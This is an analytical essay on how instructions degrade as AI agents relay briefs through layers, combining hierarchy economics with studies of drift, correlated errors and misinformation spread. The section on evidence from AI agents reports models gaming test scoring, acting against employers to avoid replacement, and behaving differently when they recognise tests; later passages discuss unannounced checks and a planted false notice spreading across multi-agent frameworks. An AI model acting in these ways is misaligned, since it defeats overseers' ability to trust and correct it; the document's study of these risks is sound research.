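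They trace the idea to an example by Roger Myerson, in which the sender uses a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. The sender releases the pigeon in only one of two situations. If no pigeon arrives, the receiver can't tell whether the sender kept quiet or the pigeon got lost, so the receiver reacts less strongly to silence. This makes the sender more willing to keep quiet when silence is the honest message.

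The contract review shows the same effect. In the noiseless model, a manager who wants 30 points more caution than the board does can tell the agent nothing, because the manager would always say "high". If 37.5% of "high" messages arrive as "low", an agent that hears "low" has to allow for the chance that the manager said "high". It therefore applies a caution of 40 after "low" and 60 after "high". When the board wants 20, the manager would like 50, which is equally far from both. The manager therefore honestly says "low" when the board wants less than 20 and "high" otherwise. The unreliable channel alone reduces the typical error slightly, from 28.9 points to 27.1.

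An intermediary can supply this noise by randomising, which is why allowing mixed strategies, in which players randomise, overturns all the results for pure ones. Suppose that a second manager wants 10 points less caution than the board. On hearing "high", which now means 60 on average, this manager would like 50 and is indifferent between 40 and 60. The manager therefore loses nothing by passing on "low" 37.5% of the time. The formulas in the supplementary appendix show that this is an equilibrium, with the same outcome as when messages are lost.

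Ambrus and colleagues show that the same pattern can arise without anyone choosing at random. If the others are slightly unsure of the intermediary's preferences, the pattern can come from definite choices that depend on those preferences. The deliberate changes then look like random errors to the agent at the end of the chain.

How much an intermediary helps depends on its aims. Ivanov (2010), in *Communication via a strategic mediator*, proved that for any preference gap there is some self-interested mediator who serves the principal as well as the best neutral one. According to Mechtenberg and Münster, this works with a mediator biased in the opposite direction from the sender, but Ivanov found no improvement from a mediator who is unbiased or who is biased in the same direction as the sender but less strongly. A company would need to know both managers' preferences quite precisely to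 use this result.

### Rents in long hierarchies

Self-interest can reduce what a hierarchy achieves even when every instruction arrives intact. In *Organizational Diseconomies of Scale* (McAfee and McMillan, 1995), people in a firm know things that their superiors do not, such as how hard a job is. They can use this knowledge to earn a rent, a payment above the least they would have accepted. In the 1990 version of the paper, the principal can recover part of the rent by paying less than the full value of the work, but this makes the firm less efficient.

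A much simpler case than theirs shows how layers can add to the loss. A task is worth €100 to the board and costs the worker some amount between €0 and €100, which only the worker knows. The task is therefore always worth doing, and everyone understands it. If all costs are equally likely, the board's best single offer is €50, and the worker accepts half the time. If a manager sits between them and keeps whatever the worker doesn't get, the board still offers €50, but the manager offers the worker €25, and the worker accepts only a quarter of the time. A second manager reduces this to an eighth.

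The decline has the same form as pⁿ, even though fidelity here is 100%. As with Williamson's control loss, a firm's output is therefore a poor guide to how accurately instructions are passed down. McAfee and McMillan conclude that a firm with a long hierarchy may not survive in a competitive industry, because the hierarchy needs rents to function. The argument barely applies to subagents run by one developer, since they aren't paid. It could matter more if agents from different companies sold services to one another, each with its own margin.

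### Whether workers know when someone is watching

Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, reached a less pessimistic conclusion about depth. In their analysis, the height of the hierarchy does not limit the size of the firm if employees can't tell when someone is monitoring them, but loss of control may limit it if they can.

Suppose every supervisor can watch each subordinate for 20% of the day. Managers who know when the owner is watching will supervise only then, so their subordinates are supervised for only 4% of the day, and the next level for 0.8%. If nobody knows when the supervisor is looking, a large enough penalty for idleness can keep everyone working all day, and supervision stays at 20% at every level. Calvo and Wellisz add that, by the same analysis, a firm has a reason to pay higher levels more even when the employees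 are essentially identical.

This is consistent with McAfee and McMillan's account, because the two concern different kinds of hidden information. An unannounced inspection can reveal whether a manager was working, but not how little the manager would have accepted for the job. Rewriting a brief is more like idleness, since anyone who has both versions can compare them. In an AI relay, a developer can store every restatement and check a random sample without telling the layers which ones. By Calvo and Wellisz's reasoning, such checks could work at any depth if the layers respond to the threat of detection and can't tell which runs are checked.

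### Evidence from AI agents

Training can give language models aims that differ from the user's, such as finishing the task or scoring well, even though they have no salary or career to protect. METR and OpenAI have reported models that exploited flaws in a test's scoring instead of doing the task as intended, and in some cases the models' written reasoning showed they knew the difference. In workplaces simulated by Anthropic, models from several developers acted against their employer to protect a goal or avoid replacement. OpenAI and Anthropic have also reported that some models recognise when they are being tested, and that this can change how they behave.

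These reports make it hard to assume that every departure from an instruction is a misunderstanding. But they mostly concern how agents carry out a task, not how they restate one for another agent, and the simulated workplaces were designed to put models under pressure. The reports therefore can't be used to estimate how often a layer rewrites a brief to suit itself. The finding that models can recognize tests may be the most relevant to a relay, because such models resemble Calvo and Wellisz's employees, who know when someone is watching. A relay that passes on every clause of a brief in a developer's tests could omit some in ordinary use.

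The evidence so far from relay experiments fits either explanation. In the office tasks of Xu and colleagues, supervisors' restatements often lost the limits that users had set. An agent intent on finishing the job would drop such limits, but so would one that simply tends to leave out qualifications.

### Telling a chosen deviation from a shared bias

To separate chosen deviation from shared bias, an experimenter has to change what a layer stands to gain while giving it the same brief. The experimenter could tell one group of layers that their score depends on how many contracts the review agent approves, and another that it depends on how many bad contracts the agent catches. Chosen deviation should shift the level of caution in opposite directions in the two groups, while a shared bias should shift it the same way in both. The added sentence about scoring might itself affect how layers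 word the brief they pass on, so a third group should receive an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

Announcing a check is a less conclusive test, because an honest layer may also take more care. Comparing its effect across clauses is more informative. Suppose layers lose 20% of the clauses that make their work harder and 8% of the rest. If announcing a check reduces these rates to 10% and 4%, extra care would explain the drop. If the rates become 5% and 8%, the layers were probably dropping the inconvenient clauses on purpose. Announcing that only the deadline will be checked gives an even clearer prediction, since a self-interested layer would keep the deadline and continue to soften everything else.

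Crawford and Sobel's model suggests a test that involves no reward. If a layer with an aim of its own learns that the next agent always subtracts 10 points from any level of caution it receives, it will adjust its message to produce the level it wants instead of the board's 60. An honest layer would also adjust, but to make sure 60 arrives. A layer that merely tends to write cautious prose would probably not adjust.

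Experimenters can also question a layer about the brief after it has written its restatement. If the layer correctly answers that nobody may contact the suppliers, but its restatement omitted this ban, it didn't misunderstand the ban. This doesn't establish a motive, because the layer may have left the ban out to save space.

When Peters and Chin-Yee told models to avoid inaccuracies, the models overgeneralised more often in their summaries, which looks more like a habit than a choice that responds to incentives. The authorisation prompt used by Sun and colleagues stopped nearly all forbidden actions, but it may have worked by reminding the agent of a rule it had overlooked. In any of these tests, a positive result would be stronger evidence than a negative one, because a model that recognises the experiment can behave well until it ends.

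## Whether language-model relays show bias or noise

A single run of a short chain can't show which of these models is right, because after three layers the fixed-share rule and a straight line predict almost the same loss. A single run of a longer chain is ambiguous too. If the board's contract review ends 14 points too cautious after eight layers, either random errors of 5 points per layer or a constant bias of 2 points per layer would explain the result.

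### Running the same chain many times

Running the whole chain repeatedly from the same brief separates the two, just as repeating a single restatement does: the average displacement measures bias and the spread measures noise. Both depend on depth, in ways that differ between the models:

| Model | Average shift after 2 layers | Average shift after 8 layers | Spread after 2 layers | Spread after 8 layers |
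|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors only | 0 | 0 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| Constant bias of 2 points | 4 | 16 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| Pull towards 90 (a = 0.8) | 10.8 | 25.0 | 6.4 | 8.2 |
| Correction of half the error (a = 0.5, b = 2) | 3 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 5.8 |

(All figures are in points of caution, for a board that wants 60 and noise of 5 points per layer.)

Ten runs would often be enough to tell bias from noise. If layers pass errors on in full, the average of ten runs after eight layers has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so a bias of 16 points would be clear. The estimate of the spread would typically be off by about a quarter, which is accurate enough to tell a spread of 14 points from one of 6, but not 8 from 6. A second set of runs, from a brief that asks for a different level of caution, would distinguish a pull from a correction, because only a correction keeps each set of results near its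 own target.

Running many different briefs once each, instead of running each brief many times, can make bias look like noise. Suppose a model always makes strict briefs more lenient and lenient briefs stricter. Over a mixed set of briefs, the average shift would be close to zero and the spread would be large, even though every shift was predictable.

For clauses, the equivalent test is whether repeated runs lose the same ones. If each layer keeps 95% of the clauses, a chain loses about a third of them in eight layers. A clause missing from one run will then be missing from another about 34% of the time if the losses are random, and 100% of the time if the model always drops the same clauses. Since lost clauses don't cancel, evidence of noise supports the fixed-share rule for clauses and the square-root law only for instructions of degree.

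### Convergence over fifty steps

Perez and colleagues were the first to measure attractors in language-model chains. They took 20 human-written texts, including scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments, and ran five 50-step chains from each. They repeated this with six models and three instructions: to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to write a new text inspired by it, or to continue it. Software scored every version for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

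In all 72 combinations of model, instruction and property, the differences between the starting texts shrank by the end of the chain. A constant bias would have left these differences unchanged, and random errors alone would have increased them about as often as they reduced them, so the result favours a pull over either model. The upper and lower limits on positivity and toxicity scores could explain part of the convergence, since the starting point gradually stops affecting even a random walk between two limits. But such a walk would spread the texts over the whole scale, whereas toxicity quickly gathered in a narrow peak near zero. Length also converged, although it has no upper limit.

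The pull was stronger when the instruction gave the model more freedom. Attractor strength, measured from 0 to 1, was between 0.22 and 0.42 higher when models continued a text than when they rephrased it. In a follow-up with one model, Perez and colleagues varied only the amount of change they asked for, from "very minor" to "radical". Attractor strength again increased with freedom for every property except length.

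In one of their examples, the starting text was an angry message to someone who had belittled the writer's service in Vietnam. After 50 rephrasings by GPT-3.5, it was a short, polite note ending the friendship. The note still mentioned the false accusation, the missing apology and the remarks about Vietnam, so the tone had changed much more than the facts. After 50 steps of "take inspiration", the message was an essay on forming genuine connections. After 50 continuations, it was a tribute to a dead friend.

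Of the tasks tested, rephrasing is the most like delegating a brief, and it showed the weakest attraction. Attraction was also weaker in Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o mini than in three of the other models, and all six models are now old. None of the four properties measures whether the task described in a text has changed. The experiment includes repeated runs from the same text, so someone could use the published data to separate bias from noise, but the main analysis fits one line through all 100 chains.

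### What randomness adds

Language models choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. When the temperature is near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely word, so repeated runs give nearly the same text and any change in the message is systematic. Raising the temperature then shows how much randomness adds to that change.

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, tried this as part of a larger study of translation. They had models translate short English texts into another language and back, 100 times in a row. The main experiments used two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and 150 texts from each of three collections (news articles, book summaries and film scripts). They used a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to check how many of the statements in each version agreed with the original.

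In the temperature test, Llama repeatedly translated 30 news articles into French and back. At a temperature of almost zero, accuracy fell slightly over the first two rounds and then held steady, presumably because the articles had reached a wording that the model reproduced in each later round. A constant bias would have kept lowering accuracy, so this result counts against the linear law. At the highest temperature, accuracy kept falling. Most of the long-run loss in this set-up therefore seems to depend on randomness.

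Randomness can also speed up a systematic drift. When Perez and colleagues raised the temperature of Llama 3 8B, the pull towards the attractor became stronger in the two more constrained tasks. The carry-over factor a and the noise σ are separate quantities in the recursion, but in a language model, changing the temperature may change both.

The random errors in the translations did not cancel either. In one chain that went through Thai, the original article reported that a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell on a car worth £50,000. By the tenth round, a bus had been fined $50,000. By the fiftieth, the bus had received $50,000 in compensation, and by the hundredth, the money had gone to a small car. The figure of 50,000 lasted all 100 rounds, but it no longer referred to the value of the damaged car.

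How fast accuracy fell depended strongly on the language. With both models, the decline on news articles was roughly five times as steep through Thai as through French. When each round went through four languages, only 5.4% of statements agreed with the original after ten rounds, and 4% after a hundred, so almost all the loss happened in the first ten rounds. A constant rate of loss would have left practically nothing after a hundred rounds, though a few of the remaining statements may match the original by chance. The score measures distortion better than lost clauses, because it covers only the statements that a version makes. A version that left out half the article could still score 100%.

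Mohamed and colleagues compared three prompts, and the one that forbade the model to add, omit or modify any detail preserved the most. Mixing models did not help much. When the text was translated through French, chains that switched at random between Llama and Mistral lost accuracy at the same rate as Mistral alone, to the precision reported, although the paper describes them as slightly worse than either model. Through Thai, they did slightly better than Mistral and much worse than Llama. When the task was rephrasing, the mixed chains did worse than either model alone, and adding a third model made them worse still. This may be because each model shifts the text towards the form it tends to produce, so the text in a mixed chain never settles.

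Apart from the temperature test, these experiments can't separate bias from noise, because they measure how far each version is from the original but not whether a second run would differ from the original in the same way.

### Loss at the first step and loss at every step

The fixed-share rule assumes that a clause runs the same risk at every layer. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, tested something very close to this. A program generated task briefs, each containing twelve facts such as who owned a job, a deadline, a budget and a prohibition. The first agent restated the brief in one of five formats, and five more agents restated it in turn, each seeing only the version before. The formats were:

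- free prose
- prose with an instruction to convey every fact and copy names, numbers and codes exactly
- JSON, a structured data format, with six fixed headings
- lines made up of a subject, a predicate and an object
- a flat list of labels and values.

At every hop, a strong model answered twelve questions using only the latest message. A program, rather than a model, then checked its answers against the facts used to generate the brief.

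With DeepSeek-v4-flash as the relay and 100 briefs per format, at least 97.3% of the facts were right after six hops in every format. All of them survived in prose when the relay was instructed to be exact. The label-and-value list did worst, but it lost 2.7% at the first hop and almost nothing afterwards. If it had lost 2.7% at every hop, only 85% would have been left. The fixed-share rule fails for this model because the loss comes from converting the brief into a new format, not from passing it on. Free prose was the only format that kept drifting, and it lost 0.4 points between the first hop and the sixth. A partial repeat with a second strong model showed the same pattern.

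Results were very different with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model small enough to run on a home computer. Across 50 briefs per format, between 61% and 82% of the facts survived six hops.

| Format (small model) | Right after hop 1 | Right after hop 6 | Average fidelity per hop, hops 2–6 | Hop 6 if every hop were like the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose with instruction to be exact | 96.2% | 81.7% | 96.8% | 79% |
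| JSON | 80.0% | 75.3% | 98.8% | 26% |
| Subject–predicate–object lines | 81.9% | 61.2% | 94.3% | 30% |
| Labels and values | 76.5% | 62.3% | 96.0% | 20% |

(The last two columns are calculated from Zeng's results.)

The fixed-share rule works well for prose with the instruction to be exact. The small model lost about the same share at the first hop as at later ones, and a prediction from the first hop comes within three points of the actual result. In the other three formats, the first hop caused several times as much loss as any later one, so a one-step test would badly overstate the loss over the whole chain. Some of the apparent first-hop loss may arise because those formats are harder for the grading model to read, but a simple search for the original wording gave similar results.

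JSON had the second-lowest score after one hop and the second-highest after six. At these rates it would overtake exact prose around the tenth hop, although Zeng notes that this is beyond the experiment's range. Its fixed headings may help by giving each fact a stable place.

Each brief went through each format only once, so the study can't separate bias from noise. Running each brief ten times and recording which facts disappeared would separate them. If the small model lost the same facts every time, the decline in prose would be steady only by coincidence, as a result of averaging over facts that are easy to copy and facts that are hard to copy.

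### What happened to planted errors

Zeng also tested whether later agents repair mistakes or make them worse. After the third hop in 164 chains run with the small model, a program replaced the name of a job's owner with a plausible name that was not in the brief. Each chain then continued in two copies, one with the false name and one with the true name.

The false name remained after the sixth hop in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. The true name survived in 86% to 100% of the unaltered copies. The relay passed on a false fact about as reliably as a true one, which corresponds to a carry-over factor close to 1.

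This is only weak evidence against the view that later layers correct earlier mistakes. Nothing else in the brief indicated who the owner was, so no reader could have restored the right name. A fairer test would have used an error that contradicted another clause, which a stronger model might have noticed.

The evidence that one error does not cause others is somewhat better. The false name did not clearly reduce accuracy on the other eleven facts in any format, but the estimates are consistent with a loss of up to 13 points in free prose and 10 points in lists of labels and values. A name is also an isolated fact, whereas a wrong deadline could lead an agent to change a whole schedule.

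### Rare, large failures

Strong models lose content when they rework a document. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduces DELEGATE-52, a benchmark built from real documents in 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. A model receives an instruction to change a document and then, in a fresh session, an instruction to reverse the change. For example, it might split an accounting ledger into one file per type of expense and then merge the files. A perfect model would return the original, so any difference is an error. The main experiment chained ten of these round trips, or 20 interactions, for each of 19 models.

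On average, the three best models lost 25% of the content, and the full set of 19 lost half. The scores below show the percentage of the original content that was recovered.

| Model | After 1 round trip | After 10 round trips | Fixed-share prediction for 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 56 |

(The last column assumes that every round trip loses the same share as the first.)

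In each case, the loss slowed as the workflow went on. The gap between the results and a constant rate of loss became much larger over 50 round trips. GPT-5.4 had 73% left after the first ten trips of that test and 59% at the end, whereas a constant rate would have left 21%. These results fit a constant proportional loss poorly, and a straight-line loss even worse. Differences between documents probably explain much of the slowdown, just as differences between tasks could explain the falling hazard in METR's data. Most models could edit Python code almost without loss, while documents in other fields deteriorated quickly. The experiment also repeated the same edits in rotation, so some of the damage an edit could do had already happened by the time it was reused.

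The averages also hide how unevenly the loss occurs. In every model, more than 80% of the total loss came from round trips that lowered the score by at least 10 points, which Laban and colleagues call critical failures. Between these failures, the models often reproduced the document almost perfectly. In 62% of its workflows, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed ten round trips without a critical failure. Better models had fewer critical failures and had them later, but they were not noticeably better at avoiding small errors.

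The recursion can accommodate rare jumps, but they change what a typical error means. Suppose that each layer in the contract review has a nine in ten chance of leaving the level of caution unchanged, and otherwise moves it by 16 points in a random direction. The noise σ is still about 5 points, and the typical (root-mean-square) error after eight layers is still about 14. Yet 43% of chains would have no error, and the others would be off by at least 16 points unless their jumps cancelled. A smooth average curve is therefore no evidence that every layer adds a small error. Large jumps should also be easier to catch than gradual drift, because comparing two neighbouring versions would reveal them.

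The comparison would have to look for different errors in different models. Weaker models mostly deleted content, so counting the clauses would expose the loss, but it would miss the errors of the best models, which mostly kept the items and got them wrong.

Short tests also predicted performance in long workflows poorly. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip (91.5 and 91.1), but after ten GPT-5 had fallen to 48.3 and Kimi K2.5 to 64.1. Longer documents, irrelevant files and a basic set of editing tools all made the results worse.

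DELEGATE-52 can't separate bias from noise either. Its scores average over different documents and don't show whether a second run of the same workflow would fail in the same place. A round trip can also hide a bias. If a model converted a ledger into euros at the wrong exchange rate and then used the same rate to convert it back, the document would come out unchanged. Laban and colleagues assume that errors of this kind are too rare to matter. Their figures for specific models will also soon be out of date, since the score after ten round trips rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, released 16 months later.

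### Copying a brief and working on it

One strong model can pass on twelve facts six times almost without loss, while stronger ones ruin a quarter of a document. Some of the difference arises because the documents were much longer than the briefs. The tasks also differed, since Zeng told every agent to pass on the complete brief, whereas an agent in DELEGATE-52 had to change the document. In DELEGATE-52, edits that reorganised a whole document, such as splitting, merging or classifying its contents, did more damage than local ones.

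Zeng suggests that a relay collapses only if its agents are weak or have to transform the content, and attributes the collapse in studies such as one by Ao and colleagues, where accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages, to the second cause. Extra work alone did not cause a collapse in another test with the strong model, where each agent first had to explain which part of the brief was most urgent. The messages became 24% to 53% longer, but the share of facts that survived changed by less than two percentage points. However, a program removed each explanation before passing the message on, so the agent's reasoning never mixed with the brief.

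Telling agents to be accurate affects how quickly a message drifts. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a review of social simulations with language models, repeated a 15-agent telephone game that a different Liu and colleagues had published in 2025. The original prompt told each agent to pass the message on "as accurately as possible". Without those words, the message's similarity to the original fell significantly faster. The review also reports no significant difference between agents given no instruction about accuracy and agents told to be as inaccurate as possible. This is weak evidence that the two groups behave alike, because the estimated difference between them was larger than the estimated effect of removing the accuracy instruction, but more uncertain.

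The review is about whether language models spread rumours as people do, so it treats the original result as an artefact. For a delegation chain, the finding means that a few words in a prompt can raise fidelity, and that Zeng's figures probably overstate what a relay would preserve without them. The replication doesn't show whether the extra loss was bias or noise, because both reduce similarity to the original.

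Clearer evidence of bias comes from agents that have to evaluate what they receive. In *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades*, Fernandez (2026) had a chain of three agents judge political claims that fact-checkers had already rated. The first agent wrote a neutral report, the second assessed that report, and the third gave a verdict based on the assessment alone. Fernandez used an embedding model to measure how far apart claims with different ratings were at each stage. The neutral report left this distance unchanged, but a critical assessment reduced it by 10.3%. Of 500 claims spread evenly over five ratings, the chain judged 91% "half-true" or "barely-true".

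When Fernandez told the second agent to look for reasons to believe the claims, the distance grew by 45% and the verdicts moved towards "mostly-true" and "true". Random errors would not change direction with the instruction, so this is evidence against a pure-noise model for agents that have to form a judgement. The exact figures are less certain. In a second sample of claims, a critical assessment reduced the distance by 16.6%. An earlier version of the paper reported 41.7% instead of 10.3% because some of the prompts were in Italian.

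A manager who assesses the board's brief before passing it on is in the second agent's position. A developer who tested that relay only by asking it to repeat a brief would probably miss the bias.

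## What changes when every layer runs the same model

The square-root law for random errors assumes that layers err independently. That assumption is hard to defend when one language model writes every restatement. If the model reads the board's phrase "with due care" more strictly than the board meant at the first layer, it may do so again at the fifth.

### Adding up errors that coincide

The square-root law holds because the n(n − 1) products of different layers' draws in the squared error average zero. If any two layers' errors have a correlation of ρ (rho), each product averages ρ instead, so

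average of eₙ² = n·σ²·(1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

The typical error is the square root of this. With σ = 5 points, it grows as follows:

| Layers (n) | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 7.4 | 8.7 | 10 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 11.4 | 15.8 | 20 |
| 8 | 14.1 | 18.4 | 30.0 | 40 |

To see why even a small correlation matters in a long chain, split each layer's draw into a common part and a part of its own:

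zₖ = √ρ·s + √(1 − ρ)·wₖ

Here s is a single random draw for the whole chain, and wₖ is a fresh draw at each layer. After n layers, the common part has a typical size of n·σ·√ρ, and the layers' own parts together have a typical size of σ·√(n(1 − ρ)). The two are equal at n = (1 − ρ)/ρ, which is nine layers when ρ = 0.1 and one layer when ρ = 0.5. Beyond that depth the common part is larger, so for any fixed positive ρ the total error eventually grows linearly with depth.

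At ρ = 0.5, the common part of the error acts like a bias of about 3.5 points per layer in an unpredictable direction. It might make one brief too cautious and another too lenient, so a developer can't remove it by subtracting a constant.

Correction by later layers still limits the error. If each layer halves the error it receives, the typical error levels off at 8.2 points when ρ = 0.5 and at 10 when ρ = 1, compared with 5.8 for independent errors. But a layer that shares a misreading is less likely to correct it, so copies of one model may also have a carry-over factor closer to 1.

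Correlation has the opposite effect on lists of clauses. On average, more clauses survive than the fixed-share rule predicts, because a model that has kept a clause once is likely to keep it again.

### Why layers err together

Layers may share weights and training data, the prompt they work from, or material that circulates among them. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, provide estimates for both weights and prompts. They asked 15 open models 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate, and each model answered every question about 350 times. Across questions, the errors of two answers had a correlation of 0.906 when the answers came from the same model and 0.591 when they came from different models.

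If those correlations held in the contract review, the typical error after eight layers would be 38 points with one model throughout and 32 with different models, compared with 14 for independent errors. Estimating a quantity is a different task from restating a brief, so the correlations in a relay could be much lower. The models tested were also small by current standards and ran with their reasoning modes off.

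On any single question, the remaining differences between a model's answers were practically unrelated. The shared error therefore looks like a fixed bias within one brief and like correlated noise across many.

Prompts added a smaller shared component of error. Some runs used a different version of the prompt, and answers from the same run tended to deviate together. This shared deviation accounted for at most 11% of the error variance in the six models it affected. A relay that uses one template at every layer could have a similar problem even if each layer runs a different model. For example, a template that asks for "the key actions" might lead every model to leave out prohibitions.

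Shared context is harder to separate from ordinary carry-over. In a strict relay, only the brief passes between layers, and the carry-over factor *a* already covers the errors in it. But many systems let agents read a common history, so one error reaches an agent by several routes. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models each route as an independent chance β that the agent adopts a false claim. With m sources, the chance of adoption is 1 − (1 − β)ᵐ. The paper's data gave β = 0.37 for systems in which agents broadcast to one another, so one source persuades an agent 37% of the time and three sources 75%.

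To test how errors spread, Xie and colleagues put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into one agent's standing instructions in each of six widely used frameworks for building multi-agent systems. In five of them, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in some systems that had a reviewer. The researchers call this a false consensus. In two frameworks with a central coordinator, a false notice given to the coordinator reached all the agents, while one given to a worker reached only 10% to 16% of them.

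Agents have good reason to trust their standing instructions, which probably helped the notice spread. When the researchers instead inserted a bare false claim into ordinary messages, it reached the final result in less than 12% of runs in most cases. The experiment doesn't show how much the agents' shared weights contributed. Xie and colleagues report 3.9 rounds of contaminated work when the correction came at the sixth step, compared with 1.0 when it came at the second. Some of that increase is automatic, because more rounds pass before a later correction.

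### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, 349 models answered 12,032 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong options at random. In a second dataset, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figures were 60% and 33%. Agreement was higher for models from the same company or with the same architecture. It also rose with the models' accuracy, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

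More accurate models agree more often simply because they are both right more often. To remove this effect, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the level of agreement expected between two unrelated models of the same accuracy. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and the researchers leave its cause open.

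Some wrong options attract almost any reader, so comparing models with random guessing overstates how similar they are. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used the other models in their sample to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs of models still gave the same wrong answer more often than these estimates predicted. The excess was modest, averaging about 0.09 to 0.17 depending on the group of pairs, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

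Newer models show the same pattern. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, a company preprint, tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mixture of mostly easy benchmarks, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.53 when they came from the same family and 0.46 when they came from different families. On a harder benchmark the figures were 0.40 and 0.38, so changing vendors made almost no difference there.

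Chen also gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all of them failed on the same 17. That is about two and a half times as many shared failures as the models' pairwise correlations predict. The variance formula needs only pairwise correlations, so it still gives the right typical error, but it doesn't give how often every layer goes wrong at once.

Numerical judgements are closer to an instruction of degree, and studies of them report even higher correlations. When 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, Kim and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.65 between the errors of models from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 for the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Both results probably overstate what the models share, because an unusual human rating or an event that no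 forecaster could have expected makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

### Whether models also share readings

These studies measure agreement on answers, not on what an instruction means. A few others come closer.

*When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) describes models following building instructions that left out some details. GPT, Claude and Gemini filled the gaps as the context suggested in 98%, 92% and 89% of cases respectively. This was correct for a speaker who relied on context, but the models still leaned towards the contextual reading when the speaker meant the instructions literally. This shared tendency would therefore produce correct readings for one principal and errors for another.

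Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) used 120 logic problems in *Not What You Meant*, including 90 whose answer depends on the interpretation of "not". When the prompt left the interpretation open, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answer to all 120, while three open models had no common default. When the prompt specified an interpretation, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol followed it without error, so a more explicit brief may prevent some shared misreadings.

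How a layer ranks importance probably affects what it leaves out. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, asked 18 models to rank the sentences of 120 web documents by importance, and compared the results with passages that readers had highlighted for their own purposes. In a typical document of 70 sentences, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared about 8.7 of their top 14, while two readers shared about 4.1. Much of this overlap came from sentence position and length. Beyond that, the models shared 2.8 sentences and the readers 0.6.

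These two models were unusually similar. The typical pair in the study agreed less than half as much beyond chance, but agreement was about three times as high between models from 2026 as between models from 2024. All the models also had the same instruction, whereas the readers had none, which may explain part of the gap. If models use similar judgements when they shorten a brief, changing vendors from layer to layer would protect fewer clauses than it would if their judgements differed.

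### The case for using one model throughout

Identical layers have an advantage that the correlation formula leaves out. A phrase like "fairly cautious" has no fixed value on the board's scale. If one layer writes it to mean 60, a layer running the same model will probably also read it as 60, while a different model might read it as 70.

Such translation errors need not build up. Suppose model B takes every phrase to mean 10 points more caution than model A does, both when reading and when writing. When A writes "fairly cautious" to mean a caution level of 60, B reads it as 70. B's own phrase for 70 is also "fairly cautious", so B passes that on, and the next copy of A reads it as 60. Because the wording never changes, the error is 10 points if B acts on the last brief and zero if A does, however long the chain is.

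The advantage of identical layers also depends on the model giving a phrase the same meaning when it reads it as when it writes it. If it writes "fairly cautious" for 60 but reads the phrase as 62, every handover adds 2 points, which is the constant bias again. A shared vocabulary also doesn't help the first layer interpret the board's words. If that layer takes the board to mean 70 instead of 60, the later layers may pass on 70 unchanged.

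Some indirect evidence suggests that models respond differently to the same wording. In *Imperative Interference* (2026), giving instructions in Spanish instead of English lowered the adherence score of Haiku, an Anthropic model, by 13.8% and raised that of a Mistral model by 8.5%. This score measures whether models follow instructions, not how they understand them. Few studies compare relays directly. In the translation chains of Mohamed and colleagues, mixed chains lost accuracy faster than the average of the two models' own rates, as would be expected from translation errors, but the estimates are too imprecise to be conclusive.

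With the correlations from Fortuna and Bertalanič, translation errors would have to reach about 21 points before a mixed chain did worse than a uniform one in the contract review (32² + 21² is roughly 38²). This assumes equally accurate models, but in practice differences in accuracy may matter more. When Fortuna and Bertalanič combined answers from different models, none of 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than a team that used only the most accurate model. A developer with one clearly better model should therefore probably use it at every layer. Mixing is more promising when models are about equally good and lean in opposite directions, like those that Perez and colleagues found to lengthen or shorten texts.

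### What a rerun can reveal

In a test where the developer knows what the board wants, they can find a chain's bias by running it repeatedly and comparing the results with that answer. In ordinary use nobody has the right answer, so reruns show only how much the results vary.

Suppose a model overlooks the ban on contacting suppliers in 10% of briefs. If each run failed independently, five runs would all miss the ban in only one of every 100,000 briefs. If the failure depends entirely on how the board worded the brief, all five miss it in 10% of briefs, so five matching results give the board no more assurance than one.

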